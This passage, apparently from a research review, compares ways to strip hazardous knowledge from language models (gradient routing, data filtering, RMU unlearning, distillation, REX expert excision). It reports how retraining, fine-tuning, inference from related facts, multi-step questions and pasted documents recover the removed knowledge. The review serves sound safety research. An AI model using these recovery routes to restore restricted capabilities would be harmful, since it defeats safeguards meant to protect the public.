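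GRAM did better than the adapters when users needed several subjects at once. With all four modules on, it predicted virology as well as with the virology module alone, while the adapters got worse on every subject when the team added them together. It is not clear why GRAM has this advantage, since it never trained with all its modules on either. Four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering would require 16 runs.

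Modules can be partly switched on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number t. As they raised t from 0 to 1, the score on that module's subject climbed steadily, reaching about 0.98 for virology, while performance on general text stayed level. A developer could in principle sell a customer partial capability in a subject, though nobody has established what partial capability in virology would allow a person to do.

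### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the data in proportion and keeping restricted text at 1% of the general text. They compared GRAM, adapters and filtering in the version that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. At every size, GRAM and adapters gave results close to those of filtering. With all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, both before and after retraining.

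They speculate, plausibly, that a small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which general text teaches just as well as specialist text. A larger model has already learned that and improves further by picking up specialist detail, which the restricted model cannot get elsewhere.

Anthropic goes further and concludes from the same results that getting around the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive with scale. The experiment did not measure that expense, because the retraining sample stayed the same size as the models grew. At 5 billion parameters, the sample was only about 0.2% of the text on each subject that the unrestricted model was trained on. An attacker who wanted to restore a larger model would presumably collect more text.

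The evidence for the largest models is also limited, because the team trained each model up to 800 million parameters three times but ran each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM run also used settings that the team would now change. Developers usually add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the batches in a sum were of the same kind, which weakened the modules, so the team showed them restricted text more often. At 5 billion parameters, the team fixed this problem by mixing the batches and keeping separate sums for each module, but left the extra exposure in place. The model's virology score came out higher than intended, and a dotted line on the team's chart marks a guess at the proper value.

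A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. With mixed batches and no extra exposure, GRAM's score on kept subjects rose from 0.75 to 1.11, while its score on removed subjects barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. The odd result at 5 billion parameters is therefore unlikely to have distorted the finding about removal. In the same check, the adapters scored 0.90 on kept subjects and 0.61 on removed ones, so they removed more than GRAM with mixed batches but also kept less. Each figure comes from a single run.

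### Absorption

With filtering and adapters, the whole model learns from any restricted text that has no label. In gradient routing, however, unlabelled text tends to train the module that already handles its subject, which Cloud and colleagues named absorption.

In their explanation, labelled virology papers first create useful virology features in the virology module. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper with the module switched on, those features already help predict the text, which leaves little error for the other weights to correct. The other weights are therefore less likely to learn the same features. This requires the module to be active on unlabelled text. In DEMix, only one expert is active at a time, so unlabelled restricted stories trained the general expert, and Cloud and colleagues found no absorption.

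Routing can also affect words that were not labelled. In a 303-million-parameter model, only the word "California" was routed to a single slot in the internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that slot also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

*Beyond Data Filtering* measures absorption more directly, using a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. When the team withheld the labels from a fifth of the Spanish text, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. With filtering, the equivalent share is 100% by definition. When the team gave a trained model unlabelled stories with all masks off, the Spanish stories changed the reserved weights far more than the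 shared ones, relative to the size of the weights.

Roland and colleagues tested the same thing on their four dual-use subjects, using 400-million-parameter models with half of all labels missing. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general. For unlabelled text, GRAM switched on the core and every module and trained them all.

| Method | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
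| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | not given in the text | 0.85 |

This is the strongest argument for GRAM over its rivals. With poor labels, isolation beat filtering by a wide margin, with slightly worse general performance. Before this, filtering had seemed to be the best that isolation could match. However, the 0.60 score was measured before retraining, so it does not show how much the core had learned from unlabelled papers. The team also changed the design for this test to get good performance, making the core slightly smaller and each module an eighth of its usual size.

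The labels were missing at random, which made the test easier than real use. A classifier misses the documents that least resemble its examples, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory method in slang, and a module is also least likely to recognise those documents. The "California" result and the Wikipedia experiment, which used a real classifier, suggest that absorption still works when labelled and unlabelled text differ somewhat. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors among the questions they most want studied.

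### What a stronger test would involve

The comparison between GRAM and filtering is more convincing than either method's score after retraining. Both kinds of model ended up with equal scores after the same retraining, so GRAM probably shares filtering's strengths and limits. SGTM and the strict filter lost all their resistance after 92 million tokens of biology, but Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about 0.5 million tokens per subject, so how much retraining GRAM can withstand is unknown.

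It is equally unclear whether GRAM really differs from adapters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues report that GRAM is better at combining subjects and coping with missing labels, but they caution that these advantages come from isolated experiments and may not hold in general. If a developer has good labels and each customer needs only one subject, their results give little reason to choose GRAM, which is more complicated.

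All of these scores are based on loss, which cannot show whether the missing knowledge is what someone planning an attack would need. The SGTM models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, and Roland and colleagues measured only loss, even at 5 billion parameters.

GRAM's models also lacked post-training, and this gap may be harder to close than the others because post-training would have to preserve the separation too. Some of the sample conversations will touch on virology, and if the core learns from them while the virology module is on, it may pick up knowledge that only the module had held. The developer could apply the same routing rules to conversations, but would then need to label them, and would want the assistant to behave properly in all 16 configurations. Anthropic has not yet had to solve this for a real product, and Roland and colleagues expect some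 developers to find the added complexity unattractive.

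## Experiments that alter an already trained model

Data filtering and gradient routing have to start before the model has learned the restricted subject. Many developers already have a finished model, and altering it takes far less computation than pretraining it again. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied the unlearning method RMU to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters in about 20 minutes on a single processor. Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, however, because the model already stores it in weights that it also uses for other tasks.

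### Misdirecting the model's internal states

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, together with the WMDP test. It acts on hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. The developer chooses one fairly early layer and draws a random direction u, which stays the same throughout. Training then minimises

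L = E_forget ‖φ(t) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖φ(t) − φ₀(t)‖²

Here φ(t) is the hidden state at the chosen layer for a token t, and φ₀(t) is the state for that token before unlearning. Each E is an average over the tokens of one dataset. The first term pulls the state for every token of restricted text towards a single point, c·u, and the constant c sets that point's distance from the origin. The second term keeps the states for ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets how strictly it does so.

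Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the state for a word in a virology paper is (2, 1), the first term is (2 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 65. Now suppose training moves the state for a word in a cookery article from (1, 3) to (1, 2.9). The squared distance is only 0.01, but with α = 350, a value Jin and colleagues used, it adds 3.5 to the loss. Training can therefore move the virology states a long way but must keep the cookery states almost unchanged.

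In pretraining, the layers after the chosen one learned to process meaningful states. After RMU, they receive roughly the same random pattern for every token of a virology question, so the model answers badly. But RMU barely changes those later layers. When Jin and colleagues used it as a baseline on Qwen3.5, they changed only layers 7 to 9 of 40. Any virology knowledge in the other 37 layers remained, but the question no longer reached it.

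Most other unlearning methods target the model's predictions. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict restricted text less accurately, but does nothing to preserve its other abilities. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. NPO makes the gradient ascent updates smaller as the model assigns lower probability to the restricted text.

### Retraining tests from 2024

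Doshi and Stickland applied RMU and LLMU, a form of gradient ascent that penalizes drift on the retain set, to the chat models Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. They tuned both methods until the models scored below 20% on the restricted questions, which is worse than guessing because the models often gave no valid answer.

Accuracy on the questions a model answers is more revealing than its overall score. On WMDP biology, Zephyr with LLMU scored 18.5% overall because it had mostly stopped answering, but it got 68.9% of the questions it answered right, slightly more than the original model's 66.5%. Zephyr with RMU got 39.1% of the questions it answered right, so RMU had disrupted the answers as well.

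The team next tried changing the wording or language of the questions and adding solved examples. The largest reported gain, 1,750%, was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the score expected from guessing. No change of this kind got an RMU model above 29.3% on WMDP biology. These results are therefore weak evidence that prompting alone can extract the knowledge.

Retraining gave a much clearer result. Doshi and Stickland trained the models for 1,000 steps on general web text that they had not selected for biology or cybersecurity content.

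| | Original | After RMU | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 72.0% |
| Zephyr, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 46.8% |

In most cases 100 steps were enough for a full recovery. Web text contains some biology, but the small amount in those steps is very unlikely to have retaught a model specialist virology to almost exactly the old level, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

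Deeb and Roger ruled out reteaching more strictly by retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others that do not follow from them. To make Llama 3 8B unlearn the facts, they used RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Their tests included the filtered WMDP questions and questions about the years of twentieth-century events. Their main results include only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy by at most 5% on knowledge it was supposed to keep.

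RMU was also tested at a higher strength, in case this limit had held the unlearning methods back. The higher strength damaged the model badly, reducing accuracy on the retained knowledge to 25%. Retraining still recovered a large part of the forgotten dates, so RMU had not removed those facts.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge when they knew it was there. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on invented birthdays until the model got 98% right. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%. Retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. They also recovered knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, though this took a wider search over training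 settings.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also would not suit a skill like programming in Lisp, where knowing some of the language helps with the rest.

Despite these results, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still compares new methods with RMU. It treats a WMDP score of about 25% as ideal, even though knowledge of ordinary biology alone may raise a model's score above that. It leaves DPO out of its WMDP comparison because DPO needs dialogues and WMDP supplies plain documents. This mismatch may be one reason direct comparisons of unlearning and refusal training are rare.

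### Copying the behaviour into a new network

The 2024 tests showed that particular methods failed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examined what would happen if unlearning looked perfect judging by the model's outward behavior.

They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean and treated Korean as the restricted subject. They also trained a reference model on English alone, which they call an oracle. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss for each token is

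KL = Σ p_teacher · log( p_teacher / p_student )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In the experiment it fell almost to zero, so the bilingual model now behaved like one that had never been trained on Korean.

The team retrained both models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, using ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The pattern was the same in 300-million-parameter models where the restricted subject was multiplication and division, and the skills to keep were addition and subtraction.

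This is a more serious problem for unlearning than the failure of RMU, because a developer could train a model until no test of its outputs revealed any restricted knowledge and still leave knowledge in the model that retraining would recover. The bilingual model can match the teacher by suppressing its Korean, which takes less change than erasing it. A student with random weights has no Korean to suppress, and it learns only from the teacher's predictions, which contain very little Korean even on Korean text.

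In practice a developer has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, makes a model maximally uncertain about restricted text. It raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The students trained on the same mix of English and Korean text as the original model, but nobody had to label the text because the students learned to match the teacher's predictions, which were useless on Korean. After distillation, the students withstood retraining much better than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data.

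However, flaws in the teacher carry over to the student. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the kept operations and 6.8% on the restricted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. Students of the RMU model were better than their teacher but clearly less robust than the reference model.

### What distillation costs

Each of these students trained for as many steps as the original model, so a developer would pay for pretraining twice. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights, and then repair it by distillation. They call the method UNDO, and it sets each weight to

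θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of −0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × (−0.30) = 0.182. Most of the damage at this setting comes from shrinking the weight, and the team found that the exact amount of noise mattered little. The damaged model then copies its undamaged self until it regains 95% of the performance on what it should keep, or runs out of pretraining text.

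More damage made the model harder to retrain on Korean, but repairing it also took more computation. In the language experiment, robustness grew roughly in proportion to the computation used. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before UNDO helped much. At the strongest settings, models treated with UNDO were as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining did and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

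Unlearning followed by distillation saves compute only for a developer who already has the model. Including the original pretraining, the total is 1.6 to 1.8 training runs, while filtering the data at the start would have taken one. But filtering requires developers to label the whole corpus and decide what to leave out before training. Many developers already distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them, unlearning the teacher first would add very little compute.

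Both experiments were also easy cases. Korean uses a different script from English, so the restricted text is trivial to identify, and it made up half of the bilingual model's pretraining text. UNDO did less well in the one test on hazardous knowledge, which used Gemma 2 2B and WMDP. It slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the MMLU score by about five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

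Lee and colleagues attribute this result to too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion used in its pretraining, and had to keep α at 0.25. At 0.6, the MMLU score after repair was 25%, no better than guessing. Repairing the small models at 0.6 took about 35% as much text as pretraining for language and 20% as much for arithmetic. If those shares held for Gemma, the repair would need 400 to 700 billion tokens. The company that made the model could train on that much text, but most academic groups could not, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

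### Moving knowledge into removable experts

With REX, Jin and colleagues try to give a finished model the kind of removable part that GRAM builds during pretraining. The method works on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small blocks of neurons called experts, and a router scores them for every token. Only the K experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

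y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weights gᵢ come from the router's scores and sum to 1. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30. All three models use eight experts per token.

REX first adds eight new experts to every layer by copying existing ones. To choose which to copy, the team takes how often the router picks each expert on restricted text and subtracts how often it picks that expert on general text. For example, if the router picks expert A for 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general ones, and expert B for 12% and 2%, REX copies B, because A is useful for almost anything. The team keeps the originals but shrinks their weights to between 0.3 and 0.7 of their former size. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for restricted text, and setting their weights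 to zero would severely damage the model's general ability.

A second stage of training then separates the two groups. General text updates only the original experts, and the new ones are switched off while the model reads it. Restricted text updates only the new experts. Both kinds of text update the router, and everything else stays frozen, including attention. Two extra losses teach the router where to send each kind of text:

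L_mass = λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z) on restricted text, or λ_s · max(0, z − τ_s) on general text

L_rank = the average of max(0, δ − (s_K − h_max)) on general text

In the first loss, z is the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. The settings for Qwen3.5 were τ_h = 0.75, λ_h = 6, τ_s = 0.02 and λ_s = 1. If the new experts get 60% of the weight on a batch of restricted text, the loss is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it falls to zero once they get 75%. On general text, the loss is above zero only if they get more than 2%.

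The second loss trains the router to score new experts below the cut-off by a set margin, because an expert just above the cut-off still takes part, even if its weight is tiny. Here s_K is the lowest score among the K best original experts, and h_max is the highest score of any new one. With s_K = 1.20, h_max = 1.15 and a margin δ of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, which the team multiplies by 30 before adding it to the total. The loss reaches zero only when every new expert scores at least 0.1 below the cut-off.

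After this stage, the new experts received 65% to 76% of the router's weight on biology papers, up from 17% to 27%. On cybersecurity text they received only 35% to 47%, probably because the team had far less of it. The stage took little training, at most 273 million tokens for biology and 12 million for cybersecurity.

The word "relocating" in REX's full name somewhat overstates what the method did. The list of training settings shows that the new experts had a learning rate of zero in four of the six combinations of model and subject, including both for Qwen3.5. Those experts stayed as the team had copied them, apart from a little added noise, and restricted text trained only the router. In those cases REX worked by copying knowledge, weakening the original experts and changing which experts the router chose.

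### Excision and cleanup

The developer next deletes the new experts. Some restricted knowledge remains in the original experts and the frozen parts, so the last step of REX is to train three early layers with a light version of RMU. The table gives WMDP scores after each step. The column for cleanup alone gives the scores of the original model after the same RMU training, without new experts.

| | Original | Excision alone | Cleanup alone | Both |
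|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% | 29.4% |

In every row, RMU alone lowered the score more than excision alone did. The finished product's low scores therefore depend heavily on the kind of suppression that Doshi and Stickland had undone with web text.

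Excision removes something specific. Deleting the new experts lowered the biology score to 64.3%, but the score stayed at about 79% when Jin and colleagues instead deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2. The two extra mechanisms helped a little, since excision with the gradient rule alone left the score at 68.4%.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the deleted experts store the biology knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But deleting the same experts before the cleanup had lowered the score by only 18.9 points. Roughly 30 of the 48 points must therefore reflect knowledge in the remaining parameters that the cleanup had blocked. The score probably jumped because the returned experts give biology questions a route around the experts that RMU had altered.

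The Intern-S2 results provide another hint. With its new experts attached, the cleaned model scored only 61.9% on biology, compared with 83.4% for the original. Fine-tuning on instructions that excluded the life sciences raised its score to 78.6%, so the missing knowledge had been there all along. This matters less for customers who are supposed to have the full model. After fine-tuning, the scores of all six full versions differed by 2.3 to 6.0 points from those of the original model given the same training.

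General ability mostly survived, apart from losses in neighbouring school subjects. Scores on MMLU and two tests of general reasoning stayed above 91% of their original values in every case. School arithmetic was less stable, and on Gemma 4, removing cybersecurity cut the score from 71.4% to 53.6%, although later fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that loss. The paper's summary that excision barely changes general ability is based on comparing each public model with its full version, which leaves out any effect the earlier stages had on both.

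### Fine-tuning for 250 million tokens

Before any further training, REX performed about as well as the best of the nine unlearning methods, excluding those that wrecked a model's general ability. It had the lowest WMDP score in three of the six cases and was within 5 points of the lowest in the other three.

Every model then went through the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning. The table gives WMDP scores before and after. For the baselines, each figure is the lowest score any usable method achieved at that stage, so the two figures in a cell can come from different methods. The last two columns differ in when the team deleted the new experts.

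| | Best baseline | REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 44.1 → 76.0% | 32.4 → 42.8% | 32.4 → 63.0% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 37.4 → 75.6% | 29.6 → 55.0% | 29.6 → 64.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 28.6 → 60.8% | 33.6 → 41.3% | 33.6 → 55.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 27.5 → 40.6% | 28.2 → 27.3% | 28.2 → 35.9% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 27.8 → 40.1% | 26.3 → 29.8% | 26.3 → 35.9% |
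| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 25.1 → 35.5% | 29.4 → 34.0% | 29.4 → 35.7% |

The paper's main results are in the middle column of figures, where REX scored lowest in all six cases. Its margin over the best baseline ranged from 1.5 points on Gemma 4 cybersecurity to 33.2 points on Qwen3.5 biology. Scores rose most after training for the methods that had looked strongest on biology. On Intern-S2, RMU rose from 37.4% to 82.0%, while the original model scored 84.5% after the same training.

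Intern-S2 biology was also REX's weakest case. The score rose by 25.4 points to 55.0%, giving the public model about half of the original's above-chance accuracy. Jin and colleagues do not explain why this model did so much worse than Qwen3.5, even though excision and cleanup had brought both to about 30%. All training used a single random seed, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary between runs.

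### Who does the fine-tuning

Only the developer can fine-tune a model with the new experts attached, so the main results apply to a model that its developer is preparing for release. The baselines have no removable part, and the team fine-tuned them as they were. The last column of the table comes from the paper's study of which steps matter, and it more closely represents what an outsider could do with the public model. All six scores ended higher in that column.

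In this second test, the biology scores of two models returned to about their levels after excision and before cleanup. Qwen3.5 had scored 62.9% at that stage and returned to 63.0%, while Intern-S2 had scored 64.3% and returned to 64.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone all of the RMU cleanup in these two models and left only the effect of excision, which would mean that about a third of the above-chance accuracy stayed removed. The cleanup held up better elsewhere. Gemma 4 ended at 55.7% in biology, well below the 70.2% it scored after excision alone, and all three cybersecurity models also stayed below their excision-only scores.

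Even so, REX beat the baselines by 4 to 13 points in five of the six cases in this test. The exception was Gemma 4 cybersecurity, where an unlearning method called PDU scored 0.2 points lower than REX. A more exact comparison is with the original models after only the cleanup and the same fine-tuning. They scored 78.8%, 81.0% and 71.5% on biology, about 16 points higher than the corresponding models that also had excision. On cybersecurity, excision lowered scores by 1.9 to 8.8 points. Deletion therefore gives a lasting benefit that RMU does not, but a much smaller one than the headline results suggest.

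Jin and colleagues attribute the better result with the experts attached to the router, which they say sends restricted material to the new experts, so that the resulting updates are made there and removed with them. This can't fully explain the result for biology, because they had taken the life sciences out of the fine-tuning data, which should have left little such material to route. Perhaps the attached experts also reduce the pressure on the rest of the model to repair what RMU disrupted. A run with biology left in the data would properly test the routing explanation.

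The order of the steps also favours REX. Jin and colleagues argue for judging a method by the model the developer finally delivers, but they applied the baselines to the base model and fine-tuned afterwards. A developer using RMU could finish post-training first and apply RMU just before release. The delivered model would then presumably score about as low as the RMU model did before fine-tuning, at least until someone retrained it.

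The paper does not report retraining any REX model on hazardous biology or cybersecurity text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, so it is still unknown what a determined outsider could do with a published REX model. Qwen3.5 returned to 63.0% without training on any life science text, so it would probably need less training on suitable papers than a model that had never learned the subject.

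## Recovery through context and reasoning

People who cannot retrain a model can still try to recover restricted capabilities through prompts. They can ask for facts that imply a restricted fact, paste in a document that contains it, or request a restricted task piece by piece.

### Facts that imply other facts

A model that has lost one fact may retain others from which anyone could infer it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. Anyone who extracts these two facts can infer the deleted one, so the deletion is ineffective.

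Let K be the set of facts that a model knows and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. One of the rules is

(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing more. If an unlearning method removes the set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned a fact k when

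k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K \ U is what remains. In the family example, the closure of the two remaining facts includes the one the developer deleted. The developer must also delete either the fact about Wyatt's father or the fact about Camila's husband.

There are therefore two minimal sets of facts whose removal would be enough, and the team scores a method against whichever of these sets it comes closest to removing:

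Recall = the largest value of |U ∩ U*| / |U*| over all minimal sets U*

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. If the model contained only the three facts, deleting just the one about Camila's child would give a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Deleting all three would give a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then made each model forget one relationship at a time, for 55 in total. Forgetting one relationship could require removing more than ten facts. The table shows the accuracy each method kept once it reached recall of at least 80%. The task-vector method trains the model further on the unwanted fact, then subtracts the resulting weight change. The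 last method, named after an earlier experiment on the Harry Potter books, lowers the probability of words that are more likely under an overtrained copy of the model.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
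| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77%, the model lost roughly 160 of its 700 facts in order to forget one. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss of accuracy, so the damage came from also having to remove the facts that imply it. On the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts, which are closer to the target.

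Three of the four methods worked better on the larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the connections between facts better, so removing one fact also weakens related ones. This explanation is a guess based on four models from different families, and those connections could also help a larger model deduce the removed fact.

Recall also assumes a perfect opponent, who can extract every remaining fact and knows every rule. The model doesn't have to make the deduction itself. This is a strict but reasonable way to judge a safeguard, because someone could collect facts from a restricted model and do the reasoning with pen and paper or a different model.

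### Clues that fall short of proof

The rule about husbands and fathers fails for stepchildren. Outside an invented dataset, most inferences of this sort provide strong clues rather than certainty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, the missing fact is easy to infer. Similarly, reports of who attends a company's board meetings and signs its decisions can reveal its chief executive.

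The researchers measure this by asking the unlearned model about possible supporting facts from a public database, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the answer options. They keep a fact if the model answers "yes" and the entropy of its answer, corrected for overconfidence, is at most 1 bit. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty that MaxEnt also uses. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% and each alternative 5% has an entropy of about 0.57 bits, so the fact counts as known. An even split between "yes" and "no" gives exactly 1 bit, the limit. A powerful language model then judges how strongly the collected facts support the forgotten one. The researchers checked its judgements against those of people.

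Wei and colleagues found that related facts could greatly reduce the effect of unlearning, and that even facts the model held with low confidence helped reveal the target. They conclude that tests based on direct questions overestimate how much a model has forgotten.

Expertise in a dangerous subject rests on many loosely connected facts, and some of them belong to adjacent knowledge that the developer wants to keep, which could help a model recover restricted material. But a developer who filters virology out of the training data removes whole documents, and most of the supporting detail probably goes with them, whereas the family experiment deleted a single fact and left everything around it. What remains after filtering might imply the general shape of a procedure without the particulars that make it work. None of these experiments used a filtered model or one with deleted modules, so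 they don't show how much such a model could reconstruct.

### Questions that take several steps

A user can also leave the inference to the model by asking a question that depends on a supposedly forgotten fact without stating it. The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tests this. For example, if the fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A model that answers "Europe" has probably used the fact it was meant to forget.

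The benchmark has six kinds of several-step question. Some form chains, like the one about Louis Joseph. Others apply a general rule to a case, refer to something by another name, combine two conditions, rule out alternatives, or reason backwards from a consequence that turned out false. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and to two Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They define forget quality as

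1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 32%, for instance, forget quality is 60%. The results varied widely with the kind of question. After the task-vector method, Llama's forget quality was 59.0% on direct questions and 63.5% on chains, but only 27.6% on backwards reasoning. With NPO, it was 71.9% on direct questions and 26.8% on backwards reasoning. Gradient ascent showed the opposite pattern on the same model, with 72.0% on direct questions and 88.6% on backwards reasoning. Two other methods made Llama more accurate on certain kinds of several-step question than it had been before unlearning. A developer who tests only direct questions and chains could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how well unlearning worked.

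The team then applied three existing recovery methods, none of which gives the model any new information. For each model, they took the questions it had stopped answering and counted how many it could now answer correctly. The table shows the average of nine results for each unlearning method, one for each combination of three models and three recovery methods.

| Unlearning method | Recovered, direct questions | Recovered, several-step questions | Cases where several-step was higher |
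|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 60% | 65% | 7 of 9 |
| NPO | 51% | 53% | 6 of 9 |
| Task vector | 34% | 40% | 8 of 9 |
| PALU | 22% | 32% | 9 of 9 |
| RMU | 41% | 44% | 8 of 9 |
| Attention shifting | 63% | 59% | 2 of 9 |

Multi-step questions recovered more in 40 of the 54 comparisons and tied in two. The average margin was less than four percentage points, though, and multi-step questions recovered less in most comparisons involving attention shifting. Qian and colleagues infer that unlearning blocks the obvious path to a fact but leaves the relationships around it intact.

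That is plausible, but part of the margin could come from guessing. There are only a few continents and nearly two hundred countries, so "Europe" is much easier to guess than "France". Questions that rule out alternatives also give the model a short list to choose from. And knowing that Louis Joseph was a citizen of some European country doesn't reveal which one. The high recovery on direct questions is the stronger evidence against these methods, because in those answers the model produced the forgotten fact itself.

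A method can also score well here by making the model worse at reasoning. On Llama, the recovery methods regained at most 12.9% of the answers after PALU, but PALU also halved the model's score on a broad test of reasoning. With RMU, the model kept 99% of that score, but its restricted knowledge was easy to recover.

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The facts to be forgotten came from public databases, and a score of 1 means complete forgetting. On Llama 3 8B, NPO scored 0.635 on direct questions and 0.406 on questions that took two or three steps. The paper's own method, NEDS, adds to NPO the goal of keeping the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. NEDS scored 1.000 on both kinds of question, although training had used only direct ones. On distant facts that the model was supposed to keep, its score fell from 0.728 to 0.698.

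Multi-step leakage is therefore not inevitable when someone only asks questions. But NEDS deliberately preserves the neighbouring facts. By Wu and colleagues' definition, the target may still lie in the closure of the remaining facts, and a person could ask for the neighbouring facts and infer the target themselves. NEDS also scored only 0.725 on reversed questions, which go from the answer back to the subject.

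Dahal and colleagues also tested a version of DPO, the method in these experiments closest to refusal training. It scored 0.628 on direct questions and 0.380 on multi-step questions, similar to NPO. The model refused only 11% of the time, so this was a weak version of refusal training, and the hardened refusal methods of 2026 might do better.

### Handing the model a document

A model can infer removed knowledge only if the right facts remain in it. If they don't, the user can supply them in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this defeats even perfect removal for any model that is good at using new information it is given.

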